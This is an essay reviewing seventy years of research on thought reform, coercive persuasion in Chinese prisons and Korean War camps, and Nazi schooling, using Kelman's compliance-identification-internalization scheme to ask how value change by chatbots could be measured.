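# Thought reform, cults and state indoctrination as precedents for value change by AI

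## What thought reform is and how its success is measured

Thought reform was the Chinese Communist Party's program for changing people's outlook through confession, mutual criticism and group study. The Party developed it on its own members in the 1940s and, after taking power in 1949, extended it to schools, villages, factories and prisons. Researchers have since applied the term to similar programs elsewhere. They have studied thought reform alongside other organized attempts to change people's beliefs and values in state schooling, religious movements, sales organizations, abusive relationships and online communities.

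Chatbots now talk with very large numbers of people every day and fit their replies to each reader. Nobody has decades of data on how this affects people's values, but there are about seventy years of research on organized attempts to change them. What this research suggests about AI depends a good deal on what counts as success. Writers on the subject have often been vague about that, partly because of the word "brainwashing", which made the subject famous.

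### The word "brainwashing"

Edward Hunter, an American journalist with a background in wartime intelligence and the CIA, brought the word "brainwashing" to public attention in a Miami newspaper article of September 24, 1950. He presented it as a translation of *hsi nao*, "wash brain", a colloquial phrase Chinese informants had used for the new government's methods. His 1951 book promised to reveal how the Communists had put a whole nation under hypnotic control. In 1958 Hunter told a congressional committee that no one had written the word in any language before him.

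In Made in China Journal's *China and the Political Myth of 'Brainwashing'*, the legal scholar Ryan Mitchell traced the Chinese phrase for brainwashing to reformers in the last years of the Qing dynasty, half a century before Hunter used the word. An 1899 essay called on reformers to wash "the millennia of dregs and filth" out of their countrymen's brains, and the heroine of a 1904 science fiction story opens "brain-washing institutes" to awaken China to modern politics. The phrase meant enlightenment, and it played on "washing the heart", an old expression for moral renewal. Shapiro (2014), in *Antedating of "Brainwashing"*, reported that English uses also predated Hunter's, in newspapers from the beginning of 1950, where "brain washing" was the Chinese Communists' term for publicly confessing one's faults. Pick, in *The history of brainwashing*, accordingly credits Hunter with popularizing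 the word more than with coining it.

The Korean War made "brainwashing" a household term. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?*, Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, described how captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ weapons. They had the same dazed look as Cardinal Mindszenty, the Hungarian churchman who had confessed to invented crimes in the 1940s. Then 21 American prisoners chose to stay on the Communist side. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said in 1953 that a brain under Communist influence became a phonograph playing a disc that someone else had put on. King, in the journal *Nova Religio*, finds motifs of evil magic in public and classified documents of the period, and argues that the idea of brainwashing had a religious shape from the start.

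By 1961 the word "brainwashing" could mean almost anything. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, describes Southern segregationists who blamed "left-wing brainwashing" for the Supreme Court's support of racial equality, and an American visitor who came home from Moscow convinced that the Russians were brainwashing expectant mothers into natural childbirth. Mao got a laugh when he told a student delegation in Beijing in 1964 that fifteen years after the revolution China still had plenty of moderates and even some rightists, because the Party could not force people to wash their brains.

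Lifton objected to the word "brainwashing" because it suggested an "all-powerful, irresistible, unfathomable, and magical" method of controlling minds. "Thought reform" translated the Party's own term, *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, and so referred to a definite program. By Lifton's account the program had two elements: confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past "evil", and re-education in the Communist image. Its designers thought of it as medicine, and in 1942 Mao had compared the work to a doctor removing an appendix to save the patient. Lifton took that self-image seriously. He thought that observers who saw only a means of breaking people and those who saw only a moral crusade were each partly right, since the program drew its force from combining coercion with an appeal to enthusiasm.

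In *Brainwashing* (1960), the social psychologist Edgar Schein preferred to call the Chinese methods "coercive persuasion", meaning the persuasion of someone who cannot leave. The term separates two things that "brainwashing" does not distinguish. Force keeps the person there, while the influence of other people changes the person's mind, if anything does. That influence comes from a small group whose members agree with each other, reward candor and refuse to drop a subject. Schein concluded that the methods were "not diabolical, new, or irresistible". Anyone can use such ordinary techniques, but his conclusion leaves open how well they work on people who are free to leave. Scholars later disagreed about this when others applied the word "brainwashing" to new religious movements. Chatbot users are freer to leave than most converts to those movements were.

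### Saying it and believing it

A prisoner who signs a confession may or may not believe it. Compliance means saying or doing what someone demands without coming to believe in it. Internalized change means adopting beliefs or values as one's own and keeping them after the pressure ends. Observers often cannot tell the two apart, and pressure can increase one while reducing the other.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman showed that public agreement is not a reliable measure of belief in a doctoral experiment published in 1953, which he described again in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). Seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Some were strongly encouraged to side with the message and promised an attractive reward for doing so, while others had much more freedom to write what they liked.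 The pupils under pressure agreed with the message more often in their essays. But questionnaires from before and after the session showed that opinions had moved further toward the message in the freer group, even among pupils whose essays argued against it. The experiment tested children's views on comic books in conditions very different from a prison, and it does not show that heavy pressure always fails to convince.

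Kelman soon found that two categories, compliance and internalization, did not cover every case. The exceptions included religious converts and the people described in Lifton's early reports on thought reform. Their beliefs had changed, not just their outward behavior, but the new beliefs depended heavily on outside support and never became part of their own system of values. Kelman therefore added a third process, identification, between the other two, and linked each process to a motive and to the conditions under which the new behavior appears.

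In compliance, people go along to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. For example, an employee praises the manager's reorganization plan in a meeting and mocks it at dinner. The behavior depends on surveillance, so it appears where the manager can learn of it.

In identification, a person accepts influence for the sake of a relationship that has become part of how they see themselves. For example, a student adopts the politics of close friends and argues for them sincerely, even at home, where the friends cannot hear. A year after moving to another city, the student notices that the convictions have faded, because they depended on the friendships.

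With internalization, people accept an idea because it fits values they already have. For example, a woman might read how a farm keeps its hens, decide that buying its eggs conflicts with her long-held views on cruelty, and stop buying them. She would do this even if nobody were watching and her friends disagreed.

Kelman tested the scheme in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would see their answers only to the first, and was on their minds during the first two but not the third. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only on the first questionnaire, those who had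 heard the attractive speaker showed it on the first two, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three.

Identification is the biggest obstacle to measuring a change of values. Converts experience it as conviction, so asking them in private won't reveal it. Researchers can distinguish it from internalization only when the relationship ends or becomes less prominent. They cannot tell which of the two has happened by interviewing members who still live with the group, or a user who still talks to a chatbot every evening.

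Compliance may also turn into belief. Leftist radicals kidnapped the heiress Patricia Hearst in the 1970s, and a camera later caught her robbing a bank with them. "I accommodated my thoughts to coincide with theirs," she said afterwards. In the interview with Harvard Gazette, Lemov took this to mean that Hearst, who was 19 and being physically abused, could not merely pretend to be a soldier and had to become one. If that is right, a person can start by acting a part to stay safe and end up believing in it, with no clear moment when the change happened.

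### Four measures

Comparing cases as different as a Beijing prison and a sales seminar requires common measures. Lifton arrived in Hong Kong in 1954 with some of the right questions: can anyone make a person change beliefs, and if so, how long does the change last? Four measures cover most of what a reader would want to know about each case.

The most basic measure of success is the share of targets who change, and people get it wrong in two ways. First, the numerator depends on what counts as change. According to Schein, estimates of how many American prisoners in Korea collaborated ran from 10 to 70 percent depending on the criterion, while the number who converted was close to zero. Second, the denominator should include everyone who went through the program, but researchers seldom meet the people who did not change.

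Duration means how long the change lasts once the pressure ends. Schein thought this depended on whether the new attitudes fitted the person's other values and whether people back home supported those attitudes. Kelman's scheme similarly implies that compliance should end when the surveillance does, identification should fade with the relationship, and internalized change should last.

Labor measures how many persuaders worked on how many people and for how long, and force measures how much physical power they had over them. The Chinese Communists claimed that in special campaigns they could mobilize 15 percent of the population to propagandize the other 85 percent, or about one persuader for every six targets. Needing so many persuaders limits how many people the method can reach, unless something else can do the persuading with less human labor.

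Recovery concerns what happened to people afterwards, what helped them and what damage lasted. It needs its own measure because an attempt can fail to convert people and still hurt them. Hardly any of the prisoners in Korea became Communists, but some needed weeks or months after coming home before they were comfortable in close relationships again.

All four measures are open to selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people a researcher can find differ from those the researcher wants to know about. Suppose a high-control group (one that regulates its members' information, relationships, time and money to an unusual degree) invites 1,000 people to an introductory weekend. Of these, 900 never come back, 70 join and drift away within two years without much trouble, and 30 leave in distress and go to a therapist. If the therapist writes a study of those 30, nearly everyone in it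 will have changed profoundly, and a careless reader will conclude that the group's methods almost always work. Yet the share of weekend guests who changed profoundly may be 3 percent, or somewhat more if some of the 70 also did. The interviews could describe the change very well, but they can't provide a conversion rate. Interviewing only contented current members would instead understate the harm, because the people the group hurt have left.

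Lifton's founding study of the field drew on forty subjects, twenty-five Westerners and fifteen Chinese, and he was open about where they came from. Most of the Chinese were refugees in Hong Kong, and many had left the mainland because they had reacted badly to thought reform. Those whom the program had won over were presumably still in China. The Chinese part of the sample therefore leans toward the program's failures, and no one can calculate a success rate from it. Lifton wanted to describe closely how the process felt and worked, and he judged that long conversations with a few people would serve this aim better than short conversations with many.

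The timing of interviews also matters. Lifton met most of the Westerners within days of their release. When he visited many of them again three or four years later, he found that they had begun to reconstruct the experience in memory, as he believed people do after any great strain. Much of what researchers know about high-control groups comes from people recalling their experience after an even longer gap.

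### Lemov's hypothesis

In *The Instability of Truth* (2025), Lemov proposed that personalized technology has produced a new form of brainwashing, which she calls hyper-persuasion. In the interview *Von ‹harter› zu ‹sanfter› Gehirnwäsche* (2025), she explained that hyper-persuasion works on one person at a time, whereas the persuasion of the mid-twentieth century addressed an undifferentiated mass. She gave the example of a companion chatbot that may draw on a psychological profile assembled from what its user has given away online.

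Lemov sees a milder form of the old sequence in social media. First, a series of shocks disoriented prisoners. She compares this to scrolling through endless alarming posts. Then came milieu control, meaning control over what people can read and hear and whom they can talk to. The modern counterpart is a feed that carries messages from only certain sources. She thinks both work mainly on emotion, particularly old and unresolved pain, so intelligence offers no protection. She once firmly distinguished the "hard" brainwashing of prisoners from a "soft" kind, but abandoned the distinction because the experiences of cult members had elements of both.

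She does not claim that anyone perfected the technique. According to Cascade PBS's *What brainwashing's dark history tells us about the online era* (2025), she thinks the psychologists in MKUltra, the CIA's secret mind-control research program, found no recipe for brainwashing an individual but did learn that mass messaging can change the thinking of a small percentage of a population. Language Log's *The conceptual origins of "brainwashing"* (December 2025) reproduces a passage in which the sinologist Wolfgang Behr observed that historians of brainwashing agree in predicting new developments and point to the internet and social media as places where coercive persuasion could take radically new forms.

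Hyper-persuasion is a hypothesis, and the four measures suggest how to test it. A measurable share of users would have to change their beliefs or values, and the change would have to last after they stopped using the product. If it disappeared soon after they closed their accounts, Kelman would have called it identification. The change would also have to happen without confinement, guards or cellmates. Asking users whether a machine has changed them will not be enough, because Lemov holds that brainwashing "erases itself" and that people often fail to notice it while it is happening. The test requires measurements before and after use, and a comparison with similar people who did not use the product. Even a small share could matter. If a service with 100 million users durably changed the values of one in a thousand, it would have changed 100,000 people. Schein estimated that several thousand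 United Nations prisoners met a milder version of thought reform in the North Korean camps, and hardly any of them converted.

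## Chinese prisons and Korean War camps

Western civilians in China went through a harsher version of thought reform than the soldiers in Korea did. After 1949 the Chinese police arrested several hundred missionaries, businessmen and professionals, most of them in 1951, during a national campaign against "counterrevolutionaries". Schein doubted that the government arrested anyone to reform them. It wanted to break up suspected spy rings, take over foreign property and collect hostages for bargaining. Thought reform was part of the prison routine for every inmate.

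Some of these prisoners astonished reporters in Hong Kong by insisting that they had spied for the United States, that they had deserved prison and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. "In order to gain self-respect one has to confess," one of them explained. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, found no evidence that any of them had committed the crimes they confessed to, and learned from the prisoners' later accounts that the imprisonment had been brutal.

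### One prisoner's three and a half years

According to Schein, the most refined thought reform took place in the Peking prison, where the staff were unusually skilled and motivated. The most detailed record of a single prisoner is Lifton's account of a French doctor held in Shanghai, whom he calls Charles Vincent. Lifton spent about eighteen hours with him, beginning five days after Vincent crossed the border.

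Vincent had practiced medicine in China for twenty years, and his patients included Communist officials. One afternoon five men with revolvers stopped him on the street and took him to a detention house. His eight-by-twelve-foot cell already held eight Chinese prisoners. Prison officials had picked them because they were "advanced" in their own reform, and each could earn credit toward release by reforming someone else. They sat Vincent in the middle of the floor, surrounded him and shouted that he was a spy and must confess, a practice they called both "struggle" and "help".

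After several hours of this, an interrogator known as the judge questioned him until six in the morning about everyone he had known in China. Nobody told him what his crimes were, since he was supposed to recognize them himself. When he said he was innocent, the judge had his arms handcuffed behind his back and then his ankles chained. Back in the cell he had to eat from his bowl like a dog, and other prisoners had to open his trousers when he needed to urinate. They told him he was choosing this treatment, because he could end it by confessing.

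On the second night Vincent invented an American spy ring, but he could not sustain the story when the judge asked for details. On the third he began reciting every conversation with friends that he could remember from two decades. He went without sleep for eight days and nights. By the end, if the judge suggested that he had passed on a hundred pieces of intelligence, he agreed.

His captors then made him list his acquaintances and denounce them. About two months after the arrest he began to learn "the people's standpoint", which treats news, information and intelligence as the same thing. Vincent had once mentioned to an American journalist that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery, and this counted as supplying military intelligence. He had also told the price of shoes to a man who knew an American military attaché, and this counted as economic intelligence. The resulting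 confession was much easier to believe than the spy ring because it described things Vincent really had done, though in terms he would never have chosen.

Around this time the officials suddenly took off Vincent's chains, let him sit down and told him that the government regretted his difficulties. They also let him sleep eight hours a night. But they still demanded a confession, and three times, when he said he hadn't done something, they put the chains back on for two or three days.

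Three weeks later Vincent joined the cell's study sessions, which took up ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist newspaper or pamphlet, and then everyone had to give an opinion and criticize the others' opinions. A man who expressed no "wrong thoughts" for a week was considered to be resisting his re-education, so Vincent offered some. He asked why China had not confiscated all capitalist property as the Soviets had, and his cellmates supplied arguments until he said he was convinced. He had the right to call an inspector if he still had doubts, but he never did, for fear of another struggle. He was also criticized for how he lived in the cell, where dropping a plate counted as wasting the people's money and taking up too much room while asleep was called "imperialistic expansion".

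After a year the judge reduced Vincent's many confessions to eight crimes. After two years Vincent was volunteering extra confessions to prove his sincerity and helping to reform other prisoners. In the third year the prison let him exercise outdoors, teach French and hold medical classes. He then signed his confession in front of film cameras, received a three-year sentence that he had already served, and within two days was on a ship to Hong Kong.

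Vincent said of his beliefs in prison, "You are not absolutely convinced, but you accept it." This acceptance seems to have been unstable in his first weeks of freedom. At dinner with a Hong Kong merchant whom he took for a Communist sympathizer, he recited his crimes and said he felt guilty. The next morning he wrote to his wife that his captors had cruelly made a criminal out of him, and at lunch he denied everything to some Jesuit friends. He explained that he changed sides according to whether he felt safe. Much of this looks like what Kelman called compliance, which continued after the surveillance ended because Vincent could not yet believe it was over. But he also missed the prison. He complained that people outside talked for hours without solving any problems, and that the films were full of shooting. By the last interviews he had concluded that he went along mainly out of fear,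 and he thought he would react violently if he met a Communist at home.

### Why the group cell mattered

Schein divided the process into two phases. In the first, which he called unfreezing, prison life wore away whatever supported the prisoner's old outlook. Hunger, cold and lack of sleep weakened him. He could not send or receive letters, and officials showed him confessions by people he respected. Guards called him by a number and allowed him perhaps two minutes to run to the toilet and back. Prisoners slept packed so tightly that they had to turn over together on a signal. This treatment left the prisoner desperate for a way out but did not itself teach him Marxism.

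In the second phase, changing, the prisoner found a way out by learning to see himself as his cellmates saw him. Schein thought prisoners could cope with threats of death more easily than with the discovery that their cellmates were sincere. Once the prisoner recognized that they were really trying to reform themselves, he felt guilty about hating them and began to want to understand them. Someone in the cell usually resembled him enough in background or temperament to serve as a model. When he finally made a confession they accepted, his isolation ended, and people who had reviled him for weeks became warm and encouraging.

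A guard or an interrogator could not have done this alone. The cellmates were present day and night, and a handcuffed prisoner depended on them for food. Whatever excuse he tried, at least one of them was likely to see through it. They could also tell him at once whether a new attempt at confession was on the right track. Schein also stressed their unanimity, citing Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. He argued that one or two people may be wrong, but it is hard to dismiss three or more who seem to have reached the same view independently. The cellmates' agreement was not independent, since they all had the same reasons to hold the view and the cell chief took daily instructions from the prison staff, but its effect depended on how it looked to the prisoner.

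The captors appealed to the prisoner's own conscience. The Communists professed unselfishness, peace and service to others, values that hardly anyone rejects but nobody fully lives up to. An instructor asked one priest whether he believed that people should serve others, and the priest said that this was his creed. The instructor then asked who had made his bed at the mission, and the priest answered that a servant had. Lifton called this "logical dishonoring" and considered it the most dangerous part of the process, because the guilt it aroused was genuine. It fits Kelman's finding that people internalize an idea when it agrees with values they already have.

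Lifton assembled a common sequence of twelve steps from the accounts of all twenty-five Westerners. Several of the examples below come from Father Francis Luca, an Italian missionary who spent three and a half years in a different prison from Vincent's.

| Step | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Assault on identity | Vincent's captors told him that he was no doctor, only a spy who used medicine as a cloak. |
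| Establishing guilt | One prisoner felt like a criminal "day and night" before he knew what his crime was. |
| Self-betrayal | A priest who had not wanted to denounce anyone later coaxed a French colleague into confessing, and washed the man's clothes while he did it. |
| Breaking point | One prisoner spent six weeks thinking only about how to kill himself. Another heard voices rehearsing testimony against him. |
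| Leniency | On Christmas Day a priest found the interrogation room full of sunlight and the judges offering him cigarettes and tea. |
| Compulsion to confess | Luca invented crimes and came to believe in them. |
| Channeling of guilt | A missionary conceded that the government was infallible, and then could not call his own sentence unjust. |
| Logical dishonoring | The instructor asked the priest about his servant. |
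| Progress and harmony | Luca felt free enough to voice doubts and criticisms to the officials. |
| Final confession | After millions of words of self-accusation, Luca's official confession ran to two short paragraphs. |
| Rebirth | Luca remained a priest, and worked on a Chinese priest to bring him to confession. |
| Release | Luca wept as he boarded the ship out of China. |

Luca's final confession contained the two crimes that officials had apparently chosen for him at the start. Lifton concluded that the officials went to so much trouble because they wanted Luca to accuse himself and mean it. The last part of Lifton's book sets out criteria for recognizing "ideological totalism" in any setting. Opponents of new religious movements later adopted these criteria.

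### How many changed, and for how long

Schein estimated that perhaps fifty Americans and Europeans at most went through the full process. The others sat in inefficient prisons, in solitary confinement or in cells with other unreformed prisoners, or they went through the study sessions as a daily ritual. Even those who experienced the full process rarely came out still professing Communist attitudes, according to Schein.

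Lifton grouped his twenty-five Western subjects by how they talked after release. Fifteen, including Vincent and Luca, were obviously confused and admitted it. Eight were apparent resisters, who denounced thought reform as soon as they crossed the border, and two were apparent converts. He called both groups "apparent" because they turned out to have more mixed feelings than they showed.

Jane Darrow, a Canadian teacher who spent more than four years in prison, was one of the converts. Most prisoners protected themselves by acting "progressive" while keeping some beliefs back, and could feel clever for doing so. Darrow couldn't protect herself this way. Her missionary parents had demanded what she called "iron-clad honesty", and she despised herself for pretending. "I was a cracked bowl," she said. "I didn't ring true." She could stop pretending either by defying the cell or by coming to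 believe what she was saying. She mostly came to believe it, although she never fully accepted that she had been a spy. Her scruples about lying thus made her easier to convert. In Hong Kong she decided not to tell reporters that her captors had chained her. Three months later, in Canada, she had begun to have doubts. Over the following years she grew steadily more critical of the Chinese government, though she stayed more sympathetic to it than most of the others.

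A Belgian bishop, whom Lifton calls Hans Barker, resisted by giving private religious meanings to the political terms his captors were using to change him. During the first six weeks he was shaken enough to wonder whether there was imperialism in him. Then he realized that his captors were attacking his Church, and as the lessons went on he began to hear "the state" as God and "the people" as his own parishioners. When a warden spat in his face, he treated the pain as a sign that he still loved himself too much.

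The most lasting convert was Father Simon, a French Jesuit who taught science. Three and a half years after his release, he described prison as one of the best periods of his life and said he had accepted everything the Communists taught except on religion. He had no Communists around him in France, and his fellow priests all disagreed with him. His belief had outlasted both the surveillance and the relationships of prison, so it would count as close to internalized under Kelman's scheme. Lifton still noticed signs of doubt, such as when Simon slipped and contrasted people like himself with prisoners who had committed "real crimes".

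Lifton regarded only one of the twenty-five, Simon, as a truly successful convert, and he knew of only one or two more among scores of other released prisoners. Most of his subjects spoke more harshly of Communism three or four years later than they had before their arrest. His sample probably undercounts converts a little. Three converts came through Hong Kong while he was there, but two refused to discuss their experiences with an American psychiatrist, and he met the third, Simon, only years later in Europe. One of the two who refused later wavered, so if the other never did, including both would give two lasting converts in twenty-seven.

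Schein reported more varied outcomes among Americans who had shown Communist influence on release. Several wondered how they could have believed what they had professed, and several others wavered between the two sides. But several still believed they had been guilty and the Chinese had treated them leniently, and some were grateful for the experience. How Schein and colleagues chose their subjects helps explain the difference. They interviewed fifteen people, three to five years after the events, and looked for those who had felt the full force of thought reform and had either changed or successfully resisted. European prisoners also told Lifton that the Chinese put Americans under heavier pressure, and he noted that the Chinese held Americans longer.

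Both researchers thought that some people were more susceptible than others. Schein thought genuine change required both a predisposition in the prisoner and a highly effective group cell. Lifton found that converts tended to feel guilty easily, to be unsure where they belonged and to think in all-or-nothing terms. But he thought everyone has these traits to some extent, so the length and intensity of imprisonment also mattered. Neither man had met his subjects before their arrest. A psychiatrist who already knows that someone converted, and spends hours hearing about their childhood, will probably find something that seems to explain it. Nobody tested whether these traits could predict who would convert.

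### How the prisoners recovered

All of Lifton's Western subjects went through a second crisis when they were released. They had to decide what they believed, and most also grieved for China. Many had spent their whole working lives there, and they could not return. For most, the worst of the crisis subsided after about a year.

Many former prisoners felt driven to lecture or write about thought reform. Lifton saw this as a way of regaining control, since a man who had been helpless and treated as a criminal in his cell could now be an authority on what had happened there. Luca prepared a report for an international group investigating forced labor, then began a study of the founder of his missionary society. He also worried about a letter he had written under duress to a young Chinese Catholic. He sent her a gift, which she refused because accepting it was dangerous.

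Others had more trouble. A Dutch priest, Father Vechten, kept asking himself why he had given in when nobody had physically tortured him. He refused to rest, bought a motorbike against everyone's advice and soon collided with a car. Barely conscious, he told the policeman that it was all his fault. He spent two years in hospitals, where he finally had time to talk about China. A senior churchman assured him that his position had been at least as hard as that of the priests whom the Chinese had tortured, and Vechten considered that conversation a turning point. Darrow relied on an older woman who listened to her for many hours without judging her and only occasionally pointed out an inconsistency in what the Communists had told her.

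A heroic reputation could make it harder for a former prisoner to admit distress. One priest gave rousing speeches about resisting thought reform and assured Lifton for almost two hours that he had adjusted perfectly. He then lowered his voice and admitted that for months after his release, every staircase had made him think it would be a good place to jump.

Some effects of thought reform persisted after the prisoners' release. A West German merchant named Kallmann, who alternated between condemning Chinese Communism and explaining its merits, introduced criticism and self-criticism meetings at home under the slogan "The Democratic Family". His children confessed small sins at first but later said they had too much homework to attend. Nearly all the former prisoners still feared falling under total control again. But they also consistently told Lifton that they had become more confident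 with other people and more aware of their feelings. He suggested that this was because they had learned how much they could endure. They may also have needed to believe that the lost years had done them some good, and interviews alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The camps in Korea

Most American prisoners had expected torture or death if they were captured, but Chinese soldiers often greeted them with an outstretched hand and congratulated them on their liberation. Officers explained that under the "lenient policy", prisoners were misguided workers whom capitalists had tricked into fighting. They said that anyone willing to study the truth about the war would be treated as a brother, and that anyone who refused deserved harsh treatment.

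Many prisoners died in the first winter. By Schein's account, more than 40 percent died within six months of capture, from hunger, cold, untreated wounds and disease. He could not say whether the Chinese were unwilling or unable to supply the temporary camps. The Chinese blamed the shortages on American bombing and were always sympathetic, which made it harder for the prisoners to unite in hating them. They also gave more food and medicine to prisoners who cooperated, so the men competed for what they needed to stay alive.

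In the spring of 1951 the Chinese moved the survivors to permanent camps along the Yalu River. Conditions improved sharply, and the staff began to break up the prisoners' social structure. They removed the officers, and later the sergeants and corporals, and put the lowest-ranking or most cooperative men in charge of squads. Even before that, they had found ways to turn the ranks against each other. They might tell a senior officer to sign a peace petition and order his men to sign it, and threaten to punish the whole group if he refused. If he sought a compromise to keep his men alive, junior officers could take him for a collaborator and stop obeying him.

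The staff banned any activity they had not organized, including religious services, and moved natural leaders elsewhere. They recruited informers and let prisoners know that they had overheard private conversations, so that nobody could be sure of his closest friends. Interrogators showed prisoners military information in a comrade's handwriting without mentioning that he had copied it from a captured manual. The staff delivered letters from home only if they were innocuous or contained bad news. If a man asked why he had received nothing, they told him that his family must have abandoned him.

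The camps also indoctrinated the prisoners, who had to attend a lecture every day and then a group discussion of its conclusions. The lectures were crude. One speaker, for example, told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. The appeal for peace was more persuasive, because many prisoners had never understood why they were in Korea. The camps held essay contests with food as the prize, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. Prisoners who consistently cooperated became "progressives", who wore a peace dove on the lapel and could move about the camp more freely. Schein thought this status mattered mainly because it let a man have friends again, though only on terms set by the Chinese.

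The Chinese got prisoners to do many things that were useful to them. Prisoners made broadcasts, signed petitions, and added peace slogans to letters that the Chinese would not otherwise deliver. The wide range of estimates suggests that the amount of collaboration depended largely on how it was defined. Schein thought that disloyalty explained little of this behavior. Most men were trying to survive, and because they could not safely ask anyone for advice, they often failed to see how the Chinese would use a statement or how people at home would view it.

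Few of the prisoners seem to have converted to Communism. Even if all 21 Americans who refused to go home were sincere Communists, they made up less than one percent of the several thousand prisoners in the camps. Schein and colleagues concluded that the indoctrination was not very effective, but that the social control was. Most of the men withdrew from one another and gave the Chinese as little as they could. On psychological tests after their release, they showed flattened emotions and were unwilling to get involved with other people, and some showed impaired thinking.

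### Thought reform among the Chinese

The Chinese Communist Party designed the program for its own people, and Westerners were a minor part of it. By Schein's account, the Party had won many genuine converts during the civil war among captured Nationalist soldiers, whom it treated leniently as long as they would study. After 1949 the program worked through study groups of ten to twelve people. Members were expected to raise doubts about the official view, but everyone else then had to argue for that view until the group agreed.

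The "revolutionary universities" offered a more concentrated course that usually lasted six months. Hu Wei-han entered one outside Peking voluntarily. He had worked with the Communist underground as a student, and a friend had told him he needed to shed his bourgeois thinking before he could find a place in the new China. His part of the university had about three thousand students, divided into classes of a hundred and groups of ten. For two weeks the staff left the students alone to get to know each other. Hu remembered eating, sleeping and talking with his group, and feeling that he was on his way to a new life.

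What the students had told each other in those two weeks then became material for criticism. Hu led his group, and the staff wanted daily reports on the other members' attitudes, more detailed each week. Some quiet students revealed that they were Party or Youth Corps members and made the criticism fiercer. No one was chained, but Hu had seen three thousand people denounce a "backward" student at a mass meeting, and he knew that a bad record could follow him for life. He became terrified that he would accidentally reveal his growing dislike of the Communists, and feared that he was talking in his sleep. When he went to the doctor about his exhaustion, the doctor told him that his thoughts were sick. One student killed himself and two others went to mental hospitals. Hu estimated that as many as a third of the students had symptoms such as insomnia or stomach trouble.

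To graduate, each student had to write a life history of 5,000 to 25,000 Chinese characters and get the group's approval for it. Someone of Hu's class had to denounce his father in it. Hu's father had cooperated with the new government on Hu's advice. While Hu was putting off the denunciation, he learned that villagers in the land reform campaign had nonetheless publicly "struggled" against his father and that the authorities had briefly imprisoned him. Hu satisfied the staff without accusing his father of cruelty. He wrote that his father's kindness to the peasants had been more reactionary than other landlords' abuse, since it helped keep the ruling class in power. He passed, left for Hong Kong and eventually became a critic of both the Communists and the Nationalists.

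Hu thought that many of the younger students, in their teens and early twenties, threw themselves into reform ecstatically. He may have been right, but Lifton's Chinese subjects did not include students whom the program had won over.

Evidence about the wider population was mixed. Visitors were struck by how alike everyone spoke and behaved, and Schein had little doubt that the program's idealism had strongly affected serious young people. But when Mao invited open criticism in his speech about letting a hundred flowers bloom, a burst of it followed. Defectors described study groups that merely went through the motions, and freed Westerners reported that the political prisons held many unrepentant critics. The outburst is good evidence that years of agreement in small groups had hidden a lot of disagreement. It is impossible to say how much, because people who kept quiet may have been either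 convinced or cautious.

### Cell and camp compared

The same Party ran the prisons and the camps, with the same doctrine and many of the same exercises. The most obvious difference that might explain their different results is who surrounded the prisoner. In the group cell one Westerner lived among several people who already accepted the people's standpoint, while in the camps nearly everybody was an outsider to it. Unlike Vincent in his cell, a soldier in the camps had an audience that would understand his jokes. When the Chinese made him criticize himself in front of his company for spitting in the wrong place, he could usually slip in enough slang to make fun of the procedure.

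The camp staff in Korea could take away a prisoner's old group, but they had few convinced people to put in its place. They carried out the stage Schein called unfreezing but had little to offer for the next stage, changing. They wanted propaganda, and a signature on a petition was useful whatever the signer thought of it, whereas the Chinese prison officials kept rejecting confessions that did not sound sincere and spent years on one doctor.

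Physical suffering does not explain the difference, since prisoners died in large numbers in the camps but hardly any converted. Force was still necessary in the prisons, because it kept Vincent in the room and was used to punish him whenever he stopped cooperating. Hu's university used less direct force but could ruin his future. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups already differed before they were imprisoned. Most of the soldiers were strangers to China, and many had no idea what the war was about. The civilians had chosen to live there, many loved the country, and some already felt guilty about their privileges. They might have changed more than the soldiers even if both groups had been held in the same cells.

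Everything known about the prisoners' inner lives comes from a few dozen people who described them afterward. Some were still frightened when they spoke, and Vincent asked whether Lifton stood on the people's side or the imperialists' before telling his story. Their memories also kept changing. Simon played down the brutality of his imprisonment, and Bishop Barker, who had admitted some of the charges against him, later told another former prisoner that he had confessed nothing. The accounts are most reliable about what the captors did, because people held in prisons far apart independently described the same struggle sessions, sudden kindness and long hours of study.

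## State schooling, propaganda and camps in Germany and China

Lifton and Schein met their subjects only after prison, so neither could say what the same people would have believed if they had never been imprisoned. Economists later found cases that allowed such a comparison, because a state's message had reached some people but not others who were otherwise much like them. The best studies compare generations of German schoolchildren, German districts with good and bad radio reception, and Chinese students who used different textbooks.

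### Children of the Third Reich

After 1933 German schools taught the inferiority of Jews throughout the curriculum. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects of this indoctrination in the 1996 and 2006 waves of Germany's general social survey. Their sample was 5,300 people in 264 towns, all with German parents and grandparents. Respondents counted as committed antisemites only if they gave strongly hostile answers (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale) to all three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

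About 10 percent of those born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6 percent of everyone else. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth put the difference at 5.8 percentage points. The difference was 3.9 points when they compared the 1930s generation only with others born before 1950, who were closer in age. The 1930s generation was also more hostile on average, by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale.

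The youngest of these people were six when the regime fell, and they still gave these answers more than half a century later. Nobody in Germany in 1996 rewarded antisemitic answers, so Kelman would not have called this compliance. But despite the regime's years of compulsory schooling and its youth organization, roughly nine in ten of this generation were not committed antisemites, at least in old age.

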